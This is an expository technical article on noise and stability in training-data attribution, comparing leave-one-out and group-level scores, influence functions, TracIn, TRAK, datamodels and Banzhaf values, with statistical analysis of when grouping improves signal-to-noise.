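# Noise and Stability in Training-Data Attribution: Groups Compared with Single Examples

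## What attribution scores measure and where their noise comes from

Training-data attribution is the study of how particular training data affect a machine-learning model's behaviour. Given a training set, a model and one of its outputs, an attribution method assigns each training example an attribution score, which estimates how much that example changed the output. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, explain puzzling predictions and choose data for later models. The idea predates deep learning, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to work on outliers in linear regression, where a single bad point can shift the fitted line arbitrarily far.

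For example, an image classifier might be trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and correctly label a test photograph of a ship. The output of interest could be the margin, which is the classifier's raw score for "ship" minus its highest raw score for any other class. An attribution method gives each of the 50,000 training images a score for this test photograph. Similar-looking ships tend to receive large positive scores, and similar-looking images from other classes tend to receive negative ones. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *Datamodels* that for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (under 0.4% of the training set) and retraining was enough to make the prediction wrong.

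### Effects as averages over training runs

The obvious way to check an attribution score is to retrain the model without the example, but two runs on identical data already give different models because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) points out that the training data cannot, by definition, explain differences that come only from the seed. The effect to estimate is therefore the difference between the average over runs with the example and the average over runs without it.

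Write f(D, ξ) for the chosen output after training on dataset D with random seed ξ, and F(D) for the average of f(D, ξ) over all seeds. The leave-one-out (LOO) effect of an example z is

LOO(z) = F(D) − F(D∖{z}),

where D∖{z} is the training set without z. A group is any set of examples that a researcher scores as one unit, such as a document, a cluster, a class or a source. The leave-one-group-out (LOGO) effect of a group G has the same form:

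LOGO(G) = F(D) − F(D∖G).

A positive value means that the data raised the output. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the single-example version the expected leave-one-out effect and writes it with the opposite sign.

A made-up example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose the ship's margin averages 3.0 with the full training set and 2.9 without one near-identical ship, and varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. The LOO effect is 0.1, but the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so one pair of runs would give almost no information about the effect's size or sign.

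Experimenters can only approximate F(D), by averaging over a finite number of training runs, and this takes a lot of computation even for small models. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of 50 removals from a set of 1,024 text sequences. The check took 2,550 training runs of the language model GPT-2 small, because each of 50 seeds needed one full-data model and 50 reduced-data models. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and data shuffling, which cancels the noise they have in common.

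The mean is also only one way to summarise how a set of training runs changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as sampling from a distribution over models and measures influence as a change in that distribution. In a one-dimensional regression task from the paper, removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. A ranking by LOO effect would place such a point low.

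### Four ways of producing scores

**Influence functions** estimate the LOO effect from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into machine learning from robust statistics. The method works out how the model's parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly less, then extends that slope all the way to removal. With N training examples and a query q (here, the ship photograph), the score is

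−(1/N) ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, ∇f(q) is the gradient of the output of interest, and H is the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature. Papers differ on the sign and whether to keep the factor 1/N. Inverting H exactly is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters, so every practical version approximates the inverse.

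**TracIn**, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows one training run. It credits an example with the fall in the query's loss at the steps that used the example. The practical version needs only a few saved checkpoints and computes

Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, q),

where wᵢ is the parameter vector at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate. This is a different target from the LOO effect, and deliberately so. If the training set holds several near-copies of an image, deleting one of them may change nothing even though the copies together matter, and Pruthi and colleagues regard that as a defect of leave-one-out reasoning.

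**TRAK** combines several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and a handful is often enough. For each model, it replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained parameters, compresses every example's gradient with a random matrix, and applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients. It then averages over the models and sets small scores to zero.

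Computing **datamodels** requires training many models. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each on a random half of the training set, and recorded the margin on every test image. For each test image, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training images were present. The regression weights are the scores. Each weight describes an example's average contribution to random half-size training sets, which may differ from the effect of deleting it from the full set. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) uses a closely related quantity, the expected influence of an example relative to a random subset of the data. Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts, accurate but usually too computationally demanding to use.

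### Seed noise and estimator error

Seed noise is the variation between models trained on the same data. It enters attribution through both the retrained models against which scores are judged and the model from which a method computes its scores. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) gives each source a separate term. The second source is easy to overlook because a single set of scores doesn't reveal it. In *f-INE* (2025), influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

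Estimator error is the gap between a computed score and the expected retraining effect it is supposed to estimate. For a single example with score s(z), one can write

s(z) = LOO(z) + b(z) + e(z).

The term e(z) is random and averages to zero over repeated computations, while b(z) is systematic and stays the same in each one.

Seed noise in the underlying model contributes to e(z), and each attribution method adds noise of its own. TRAK draws a random matrix. LiSSA, an iterative routine for approximating H⁻¹, estimates curvature from random mini-batches, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that this sampling raises its variance. For datamodels, the main source of noise is the limited number of retrained models, because the regression recovers its true weights only asymptotically, as *DsDm* (2024) explains. In each case, averaging scores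 over E independent repetitions, each using separately trained models, divides the variance of e(z) by E. Averaging does not change b(z), so an almost perfectly repeatable score can still be wrong.

For influence functions the systematic part has several sources:

- **Curvature approximation.** Practitioners replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix. The popular EK-FAC method builds one for each layer out of two much smaller matrices. Its approximation error is fixed once the fit is done, so long as one keeps that fit.
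- **Damping.** Adding a small constant λ to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible. It also acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, so the estimate describes a model that stays closer to where it began than a retrained one would.
- **Linear extrapolation.** The formula takes a slope that holds for a tiny change in an example's weight and extends it to complete removal.

Researchers measure how much such errors matter by comparing two lists of numbers, using either Pearson or Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the lists follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures only how well the lists agree on order. The field's standard accuracy test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is a Spearman correlation over models retrained on random subsets.

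*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) attributes the gap between influence functions and retraining mostly to damping, to stopping training before it has converged, and to the difference between retraining from fresh weights and continuing from the trained ones. Linear extrapolation and the approximate solver for H⁻¹ contributed little. In a small network for handwritten digits, influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of −0.55 with the effects of retraining from scratch, but 0.98 with the effects of a more local change, which adjusts the trained model to drop the example while holding its parameters and its other predictions close to their old values.

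The experiment retrained only once per deleted example, so the −0.55 mixes systematic error with any noise from a single run. The 0.98 is more informative, because it means that the computation worked well and that most of the disagreement came from the choice of target. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls separating the target from its approximation a major methodological lesson of recent attribution work. The distinction matters here because averaging over seeds brings a score closer to the quantity its formula targets, and for influence functions that quantity may not be the LOO effect.

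### Three practices that share the name "group-level attribution"

**Summing per-example scores** is the most common way to score a group. The researcher computes s(z) for each member and adds the results. This relies on additivity, the assumption that a group's effect equals the sum of its members' separate effects. Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of attribution methods are additive. Influence functions are additive by construction because a first-order approximation in the example weights is already a sum. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), who built the open-source attribution library *Bergson*, explicitly assume that, for the methods they implement, the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one.

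**Scoring the group directly** means computing one number for the whole group. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to the influence formula, because removing a whole group can change the best-fitting parameters too much for a first-order estimate to be accurate. In linear models, the extra term brought the scores closer to the true effects. TracIn also extends easily to a whole dataset, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024).

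The gradient of a group's total loss is the sum of its members' gradients. Any formula that is linear in the training gradient, such as TracIn or the ordinary influence function, therefore gives the same score whether we apply it to the group directly or add up its members' scores. The two methods give different scores only when the formula has a nonlinear component, such as a second-order term.

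**Retraining without the group** measures the LOGO effect itself. The experimenter trains R models with the group and R without it, then subtracts one average output from the other. If all the seeds are independent, the variance of the result is

[σ²(D) + σ²(D∖G)] / R,

where σ²(D) is the variance of the output between seeds for dataset D. No gradient or curvature estimate is involved. The training recipe still matters, because dropping a large source also shortens training unless the experimenter holds the number of steps fixed. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, the conventional leave-dataset-out comparison overestimates the influence of large datasets.

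Each practice is subject to a different mix of errors. In the table, the two practices that compute scores use influence functions.

| Practice | Seed noise | Other random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing per-example scores | Enters through the trained model behind the scores | Sampling in the curvature estimate or solver | Curvature, damping and extrapolation errors of every member, plus any failure of additivity |
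| Scoring the group directly | Enters through the trained model behind the score | Sampling in the curvature estimate or solver | Curvature and damping errors; a second-order term can reduce extrapolation error |
| Retraining without the group | Enters through both sets of retrained models | None | None for the LOGO effect under the chosen recipe |

Summing scores over more group members does not necessarily cancel the noise when all the scores come from one trained model. That model's peculiarities affect every score, so the errors can be in the same direction.

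Systematic error can increase as groups grow. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the training data in their 2022 experiments, the linear-extrapolation error, which was minor for single examples, rose sharply. So did the gap between continuing from trained weights and retraining from scratch. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. A sum of scores over a large group may therefore vary less from seed to seed than the scores of its members but be further from the LOGO effect.

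## Statistical theory of when grouping raises the signal-to-noise ratio

A group's score can be more reliable than a single example's because the group has a larger effect, or because the errors in its members' scores partly cancel. Retraining without the group benefits from the larger effect, and the gain can be very large. Adding up per-example scores relies on cancellation, which is much less dependable.

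### Retraining without a group

Take the LOGO comparison between R models trained with a group of m examples and R models trained without it. If the output has the same standard deviation σ between seeds in both arms, the variance given earlier simplifies to

2σ²/R.

The noise term does not include the size of the group, because each model contributes one output with one draw of seed noise whether the experimenter has removed one example or 500.

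The expected effect does depend on m. Assume for the moment that effects add up and that each member alone would change the output by an amount of size δ. In a coherent group, the total is mδ. If each member's direction is random, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) total is √m·δ. If half the members raise the output and half lower it equally, the total is zero. Many real groups will be a mixture. When the members' effects are independent, with mean a and standard deviation d, the mean square of the group's effect is

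m²a² + md².

A group's effect grows roughly like √m when the group is small and like m once m is well above (d/a)², where m is the number of members and a and d are the mean and standard deviation of their individual effects. If the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, the growth shifts from √m to m at around 100 members.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the expected effect, Δ, divided by the standard error of the comparison, σ√(2/R). For the effect to be two standard errors, R must equal 8σ²/Δ². Because Δ is squared, a coherent group of m examples needs 1/m² as many seeds as one of its members, and a group with random signs needs about 1/m as many.

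The numbers below are invented, with a per-example effect of 0.0001 and a run-to-run σ of 0.05.

| Data removed | Expected effect | Seeds per arm for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 0.0001 | 2,000,000 |
| Coherent group of 500 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Group of 500 with random signs | about 0.0022 | about 4,000 |
| 250 examples that raise the output and 250 that lower it equally | 0 | no number is enough |

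An effect of exactly two standard errors would pass a two-standard-error threshold in only about half of all experiments, and raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many seeds. The figure for random signs is a typical value. More than a third of such groups would have less than half the listed effect and would need over 16,000 seeds.

*f-INE* uses the same comparison to define influence as how easily a statistical test can tell runs that included a subset from runs that did not. If the two sets of outputs are normally distributed with equal spread, influence reduces to a single number μ, the shift in the mean divided by σ. The paper gives a central-limit argument that training comes close to this case because it is a long chain of similar steps. In the invented example, μ is 0.002 for the single example and 1 for the coherent group. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on one run would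 detect the removal of the coherent group 26% of the time and the removal of the single example 5.02% of the time, barely above the 5% expected from guessing.

The effect of a single example also becomes harder to measure as the training set grows. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing one example out of billions is unlikely to cause any statistically significant change, so attribution to single examples "may be ill-defined". The paper cites algorithmic stability and differential privacy, two properties that limit how far one example can change a trained model. "Ill-defined" seems too strong, because the LOO effect is still a definite difference between two averages, though it may be too small to measure.

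*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) gives a rate for this decline. When performance is a log-likelihood, the change from adding one point to a set of size n shrinks like 1/n² under mild conditions. Kwon and Zou also flipped the labels of 10% of the points in several 200-point datasets. Mislabelled and correct points made clearly different contributions to small subsets, but were hard to tell apart in subsets of more than 150 points. The noise in their theorem comes from which other data points are present, not from training seeds, but a shrinking signal is a problem in either case.

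If the effect of each example shrinks as 1/N, where N is the size of the training set, the number of seeds needed to measure one example's effect grows as N². A coherent group that makes up a fixed share of the data keeps the same total effect, so measuring it takes the same number of seeds at any N.

Pairing runs by seed reduces the variance to 2σ²(1 − r)/R, where r is the correlation between the two outputs in a pair. With r = 0.9, the single example in the table would need 200,000 pairs instead of 2,000,000. In its leave-one-out check, *LoRIF* deleted each example from its original mini-batch, which shrank from eight sequences to seven, and left every later batch unchanged. Removing a large group changes many more batches, so pairing probably helps less.

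The assumption that a coherent group's effect grows in proportion to m may not hold in practice. *LoRIF* also reports an experiment that removed the sequences with the highest attribution scores from a set of 232,585 and retrained GPT-2 small. Averaged over ten test passages, removing the top 128 raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, by 0.87, and removing the top 2,325 raised it by 2.87. The larger group had 18 times as many sequences but just over three times the effect, which is less than even √m growth would give. One reason is that a ranked list starts with the strongest examples, so enlarging the group adds weaker ones. Part of the increase in perplexity also came from shorter training, since the number of passes over the data stayed fixed.

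A group's effect can also grow faster than its size m. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 to make a model misclassify certain test images. Removing a random half of all the training images, poisoned and clean, did not change the wrong prediction they examined, but the wrong label's score dropped to zero when very little data remained. Each poisoned image had a leave-one-out (LOO) effect close to zero because the other 49 were enough to cause the error. When effects are not additive in this way, a group can be easier to detect than its members' individual effects suggest.

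### Summing scores from one trained model

A researcher who already has a score for every example can add up the scores in each group. We can model each score as a true effect plus a random error. The true effects have variance τ² across examples, and the errors have variance ν² and are unrelated to the true effects. Within a group, the true effects of any two members have correlation ρs, and their errors have correlation ρe.

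The variance of a sum of m terms consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. The group's true effect therefore has variance mτ²[1 + (m − 1)ρs], and its error has variance mν²[1 + (m − 1)ρe]. Dividing one by the other gives

(τ²/ν²) × [1 + (m − 1)ρs] / [1 + (m − 1)ρe].

This signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of true effects between groups divided by the variance caused by noise. Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect, which measures how much precision a survey loses by sampling whole clusters of similar people.

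Grouping raises the ratio only if ρs is greater than ρe. With randomly formed groups and independent errors, both correlations are zero and the ratio stays at τ²/ν². The errors in such groups partly cancel, but so do the differences between examples that would distinguish one group from another. If ρe is above zero, the ratio approaches (τ²/ν²)(ρs/ρe) as groups get larger, so it cannot grow without limit.

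Reliability, the share of the observed variance that would reappear with new seeds, equals the signal-to-noise ratio divided by one plus that ratio. The table again uses invented values, with τ²/ν² = 0.05 and m = 100. A ratio this low means that the noise is much larger than the signal. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) describes a similar situation in practice, where noise from initialisation and batch composition often overshadows the influence of an individual example.

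| Units scored | ρs | ρe | Variance ratio | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single examples | – | – | 0.05 | 5% |
| Random groups, independent errors | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Weakly related members, independent errors | 0.1 | 0 | 0.55 | 35% |
| Strongly related members, independent errors | 0.5 | 0 | 2.53 | 72% |
| Weakly related members, slightly correlated errors | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 21% |
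| Effects and errors equally correlated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Errors more correlated than effects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1% |

An error correlation of only 0.01 lowers the reliability of these groups from 35% to 21%. With 100 members, (m − 1)ρe is about 1, which doubles the variance of the group's error.

Errors are likely to be correlated when all the scores come from one checkpoint. Suppose a training set contains 100 exact copies of a document. Influence functions give each copy the same score, because each has the same gradient, so each score has the same error. Adding the scores multiplies both the signal and the error by 100, which leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. Retraining without the 100 copies, by contrast, would measure their joint effect against a single draw of seed noise per run.

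The same mechanism has a weaker effect in groups of similar examples. Suppose a different seed changes the query's gradient by a vector v. The influence score of training example z then changes by −(1/N) vᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), so the scores of examples with similar gradients change by similar amounts. Similarity therefore tends to increase ρe as well as ρs, and clustering examples by their gradients may improve the signal-to-noise ratio less than the clusters' coherence would suggest.

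A shared baseline causes a similar problem even when the scores come from retraining. Suppose an experimenter trains R new models to measure each member's LOO effect, but compares them all with the same R full-data models. Any error in the baseline average then enters every estimate, and the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of one half. Adding up the estimates can at best double the variance ratio, no matter how large and coherent the group is.

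A baseline error shifts every leave-one-out (LOO) estimate by the same amount, so it does not change the order of single examples or of equally large groups. But it can change the sign of a group's total, and it can reorder groups of different sizes, because a sum over 1,000 members includes the shift 1,000 times.

### Averaging over seeds and averaging over examples

When a researcher averages scores over E separately trained models, the random error in a group's average score per member has variance

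(ν²/E) × [ρe + (1 − ρe)/m].

Adding members reduces only the term (1 − ρe)/m, while adding seeds reduces the whole expression. With ρe = 0.1, the bracket equals 0.109 for a group of 100 and is still 0.100 for a group of 10,000. Using ten models instead of one divides the variance by ten for either group size.

Averaging over seeds also keeps a separate score for each example. With 20 models, the single examples in the table would have a variance ratio of 1 and a reliability of 50%. Grouping 100 weakly related examples with independent errors improves the ratio as much as averaging over about 11 models would, but it yields only a score for the group. A researcher with enough computing power can do both, and the two improvements multiply.

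Neither kind of averaging reliably removes the systematic error b(z). Averaging over seeds leaves it unchanged, so the mean squared error, b(z)² + ν²/E, never falls below b(z)². Averaging over examples can cancel the part that differs in sign between members, but any common part accumulates as a coherent signal does. If damping made every member's score 30% too small, the group's total would be 30% too small at any group size. Vary and colleagues describe a similar problem in evaluating attribution methods. Averaging an accuracy measure over many queries reduces its sampling variance but does not remove the bias from testing on too few training subsets.

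The gap between reliability and accuracy can be large. Keep τ² = 0.05 and ν² = 1, and add systematic errors that also have a variance of 0.05 between examples and are unrelated to the true effects. After averaging over 200 models, the scores would have a reliability of 95%, because the systematic errors reappear in every repeat. Their Pearson correlation with the true effects would be only 0.69. (Noise on the retraining side weakens measured correlations further, which matters for the linear datamodeling score.)

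### Designs that reuse every retrained model

Hammoudeh and Lowd state that measuring one LOO effect by retraining requires Ω(1/σ²) models, and that measuring the effects of all n training examples requires Ω(n/σ²). The symbol Ω means that the number of models grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. Here σ is the target precision, the standard deviation the researcher will accept in each estimate, not the seed noise it denotes elsewhere in this section. The count comes from *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, which notes that a precision of 0.1 on 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs.

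Using groups reduces the computation needed in two ways. Ley and colleagues point out that there are fewer groups than examples, so leaving out each of k groups in turn takes k + 1 models, instead of n + 1 for n examples, before any repetition over seeds. Coherent groups also have larger effects than single examples, so the estimates don't need to be as precise.

However, these counts assume that each retrained model gives information about only one unit. Statisticians have long known a more efficient approach from the problem of weighing several objects on a balance. For the same total number of weighings, weighing the objects together in different combinations gives more precise results than weighing each one alone.

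*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* applies this idea to training data. Each model trains on a random 70% of the examples. The estimate for an example is the average outcome of the models trained with it minus the average outcome of the models trained without it. Every model therefore contributes to every estimate, which reduces the number of models needed from on the order of n/σ² to 1/σ². The outcomes are probabilities of a correct prediction, and with the 4,000 models used for CIFAR-100, the paper's error bound implies a standard error of at most about 0.035 per estimate.

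Reuse considerably changes the comparison between examples and groups. Suppose the training set in the invented example has 50,000 examples that each raise the output by 0.0001, divided into 100 coherent groups of 500. The table gives the total number of training runs needed to measure every unit's effect at two standard errors.

| Design | All 50,000 examples | All 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out each unit in turn, with a shared baseline | about 100 billion | about 800 |
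| Train on random halves of the units and reuse every model | about 4.2 million | about 410 |

Reuse cuts the compute needed to measure single examples by a factor of about 24,000, but only halves it for groups. Groups benefit less because only 100 of them share each model, and the random presence or absence of the other 99 adds far more variance than the seeds do. A regression on all the groups at once could remove much of that extra variance if there are more models than groups. With reuse, measuring groups still takes about 10,000 times less compute than measuring single examples, almost entirely because groups have larger effects. Like datamodels, the reuse design measures average effects in half-size training sets, not LOO or LOGO effects.

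Lin and colleagues further reduce the number of models needed by assuming that only k of the N examples have a noticeable effect. They include examples at random, with an inclusion rate that varies between models, and fit a LASSO regression, which pushes small coefficients to zero. The number of models then grows like k log N. Their method can also choose sources at random first, then examples from each chosen source, so one set of models can score both sources and examples.

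One test of the two-level design used Amazon reviews by 300,000 users, divided into 300 groups by time, with poisoned data planted in two of the groups. The method identified the poisoned groups from relatively few models. With about 1,500 models, it also found 60% of the individual poisons with almost no false positives, while the version without groups had detected nothing. Planted poison suits the method because a handful of users account for nearly the whole effect. An ordinary prediction that depends a little on thousands of examples would violate the sparsity assumption, so grouping would reduce the number of models needed by less.

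### Rank stability and the safety margin

Many uses of attribution need only the order of the scores, for instance to discard the worst tenth of a dataset. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, study how much noise such an order can withstand. They consider a family of scores called semivalues. Each one averages an example's marginal contribution, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S), over subsets S of the training data, where U(S) is the performance of a model trained on S. The scores differ in how they weight the subsets:

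- The LOO effect uses only the full training set.
- The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives every subset size the same total weight.
- The Banzhaf value gives every individual subset the same weight, so subsets of about half the data dominate.

Suppose that, at every subset size, adding example i leads on average to a performance at least g higher than adding example j. Training noise replaces U with a perturbed version Û, and the safety margin is the smallest distance between U and Û that could reverse or tie the order of such a pair. The distance is Euclidean, over all 2ⁿ subsets of the n training examples. Wang and Jia prove that the margin is g for the LOO effect, between g and g(n − 1) for the Shapley value, and g·2^(n/2−1) for the Banzhaf value, the largest of any semivalue. The LOO effect has a small margin because it depends on so few models that a little noise in their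 performance can reverse a ranking.

The exponential advantage is less dramatic than it looks because the distance adds up noise over 2ⁿ subsets. If the noise is spread evenly, the Banzhaf margin allows a perturbation of only g/2 per subset. For two single examples whose effects differ by 0.0001, the guarantee covers noise of up to 0.00005 per subset, far below a σ of 0.05. The theorem also applies to groups, and a gap of 0.1 between two groups would be just large enough to cover that σ.

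In practice the Banzhaf ranking can stay the same under much more noise than this, because independent errors cancel over many subsets. The guarantee doesn't account for this cancellation because it covers the worst possible noise, including noise that an adversary chooses. Wang and Jia acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known. They chose a worst-case guarantee partly because the real noise is hard to analyse, even for a one-variable linear regression with a random starting point.

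In their experiments, Banzhaf values were much more stable under ordinary seed noise than LOO effects or Shapley values. They scored 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs with different training seeds. The average Spearman correlation between runs was about 0.001 for LOO effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf value also suits the reuse design because it equals the average performance of models trained with an example minus the average of those trained without it, over uniformly random subsets. Estimating it this way takes about n times fewer models than measuring each example separately. No other semivalue has an estimator of this form.

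A steadier ranking was not always more useful. Wang and Jia also used the scores to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets and measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf value scored 0.22, compared with 0.15 for the Shapley value and 0.09 for LOO. On the Wind dataset, the Shapley value scored 0.57, compared with 0.36 for the Banzhaf value.

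## Repeated training runs and the instability of per-example scores

The benefit of grouping examples depends on how noisy their individual scores are. Researchers can measure this noise by training the same model several times, scoring every example after each run, and comparing the scores. If each score is a fixed part plus a random error that is independent between runs, the correlation between two runs' scores equals the reliability of one run's scores.

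### Early measurements with four seeds

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small convolutional image classifiers on two easy tasks. One was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 1,000 training images from the MNIST digit collection. The other was to tell As from Bs, with about 800 images from the CoMNIST set of handwritten letters. They varied one source of randomness at a time and used four seeds for each, which gives six pairs of models per source. For each of 200 test images, they compared the scores of all the training images between the two models in each pair.

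Besides LOO retraining, influence functions and TracIn, the researchers tested three scores that need less computation. Grad-Dot is the dot product of the training and test examples' gradients at the end of training, and Grad-Cos is the cosine of the angle between those gradients. Representer point selection splits a prediction into contributions from training examples, based partly on how similar their last-layer features are to the test example's. The table gives the MNIST results. The overlap column is the share of the top-scoring tenth of examples that two runs have in common, which would be 10% by chance.

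| Method | Pearson, new initialisation | Spearman, new initialisation | Top-tenth overlap, new initialisation | Pearson, new data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO retraining | 0.043 | 0.037 | 19% | 0.112 |
| Influence functions | 0.023 | 0.014 | 26% | 0.071 |
| TracIn, every step | 0.574 | 0.693 | 55% | 0.354 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.782 | 0.830 | 56% | 0.849 |
| Representer points | 0.862 | 0.906 | 62% | 0.972 |
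| Grad-Dot | 0.782 | 0.664 | 59% | 0.933 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.955 | 0.867 | 55% | 0.976 |

A correlation of 0.043 means that a new initialisation would reproduce only about 4% of the variance in LOO scores. If errors are independent across runs, averaging about 22 runs would raise the reliability to 50%, and averaging about 200 would raise it to 90%. These estimates are rough. When K and Søgaard later compared 50 pairs of models that differed in both initialisation and data order, the Pearson correlation for LOO on MNIST was 0.238, but the Spearman correlation was still only 0.050. A few extreme scores probably account for the higher Pearson figure.

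The top tenth of LOO and influence-function scores overlapped more than expected by chance, even though the correlations were near zero. One possible reason is that some images, such as badly drawn digits, have large effects in every run but not always in the same direction.

K and Søgaard recommended averaging scores over models, and compared averages from two separate sets of 20 models. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation for checkpoint TracIn rose from 0.746 to 0.936. For LOO it rose from 0.050 to 0.130, but would have reached about 0.5 if the errors had been independent and equal in size. The correlation for influence functions did not rise. Their scores changed a lot with small changes in damping, so a few models with extreme scores may have dominated each average.

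### Why a stable score can be wrong

A score that compared only the pixels of the training and test images would be identical in every run but contain no information about what the model had learned. Grad-Cos may be stable partly for a similar reason. In a task with two classes, gradients from the same class tend to point in similar directions, and gradients from different classes in opposite directions. A score that reflected only whether two images share a label would therefore look very stable. On CoMNIST, Grad-Cos had a Pearson correlation of 0.963 between initialisations, but only 35% of the top tenth stayed the same. One would expect this if the division between classes reappears in each run while the order within a class changes.

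K and Søgaard tested the methods' usefulness separately by poisoning the training data. For MNIST, they added a small trigger pattern to 100 training images of 0s and relabelled them as 1s, then tested the models on images with the same trigger. A good method should score the poisoned training images above the clean ones. With scores averaged over 20 models, every method passed on MNIST. On CoMNIST, both versions of TracIn and Grad-Cos passed, while influence functions, representer points and Grad-Dot failed. K and Søgaard conclude that the most stable methods performed worst. This is true of representer points and Grad-Dot, but Grad-Cos was also among the most stable methods and passed both tests.

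The paper also rejects LOO retraining as a gold standard, partly because near-duplicates can hide each other's effects and partly because LOO scores are unstable. The instability is the weaker reason, because repeating the retraining can reduce the noise without changing the quantity being measured.

### Testing leave-one-out effects against seed noise

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether LOO effects are large enough to distinguish from training noise. They trained on 150 MNIST images from three classes and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, sets small enough to retrain with each image left out in turn. With 900 test images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, this gave 135,000 and 250,000 training-test pairs, respectively.

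For each training set, full or reduced, the experimenters trained with ten seeds and kept the checkpoints from the last five epochs, which gave 50 models per set. They then used a t-test to compare the test image's loss under the 50 full-data models with its loss under the 50 reduced-data models. A low p-value means the average difference is large relative to the noise. The table shows the p-values averaged over all pairs. For the vision transformer, a larger type of image model, they started from pretrained weights and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA.

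| Model | What varied between seeds | MNIST, 150 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Three-layer network | Initialisation | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Two-layer network | Batch composition only | 0.025 | 0.487 or 0.623 |
| Vision transformer with LoRA | Batch composition only | 0.786 | 0.777 |

The paper gives two different p-values for the two-layer network on CIFAR-10 when only batch composition varies. Fixing the initialisation lowered the p-values even if the higher figure is used, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that initialisation is a larger source of noise than batch composition.

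They also conclude that attribution becomes less reliable as models become more complex. The evidence is the transformer, whose p-values were much higher than the two-layer network's when only the batches varied. Adding a third layer made little difference. The paper's main comparison sets the three-layer network's 0.370 on MNIST beside the two-layer network's 0.025, but according to its appendix the three-layer runs varied the initialisation. The two-layer figure with varied initialisation is 0.331.

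### A problem with the test's standard error

The t-test pairs every full-data model with every reduced-data model and treats the 2,500 resulting differences as independent, although they come from only 50 models on each side. If all the models were independent, the variance of the average difference would be 2σ²/50, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss across models on one side. The test uses 2σ²/2,500, so its standard error is about seven times too small. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, which could raise the factor to about 16.

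A standard error that is too small produces p-values that are too low. When all effects are zero, p-values from a valid test average 0.5. With this standard error, they would average only 0.04 to 0.09. Most of the published averages are far higher, and several are above 0.5, so the assumption that the two sides are independent must also be wrong.

Matched seeds probably explain this. The runs with and without a given image used the same initialisations, and the experimenters removed the image by setting its weight in the loss to zero, which left the rest of its batch intact. The two models in a matched pair can therefore be nearly identical. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed errors, an average p-value of 0.692 requires a correlation above 0.99 between matched runs.

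The test therefore compares the effect of removing an image with the spread between unmatched models. The high p-values are good evidence that this effect is small. On the same rough calculation, it is typically one or two per cent of σ in the CIFAR-10 experiment with varied initialisation. The p-values are not evidence that the effect changes from seed to seed. A paired test would examine that directly, by taking the difference within each of the ten seeds and checking whether the ten differences agree.

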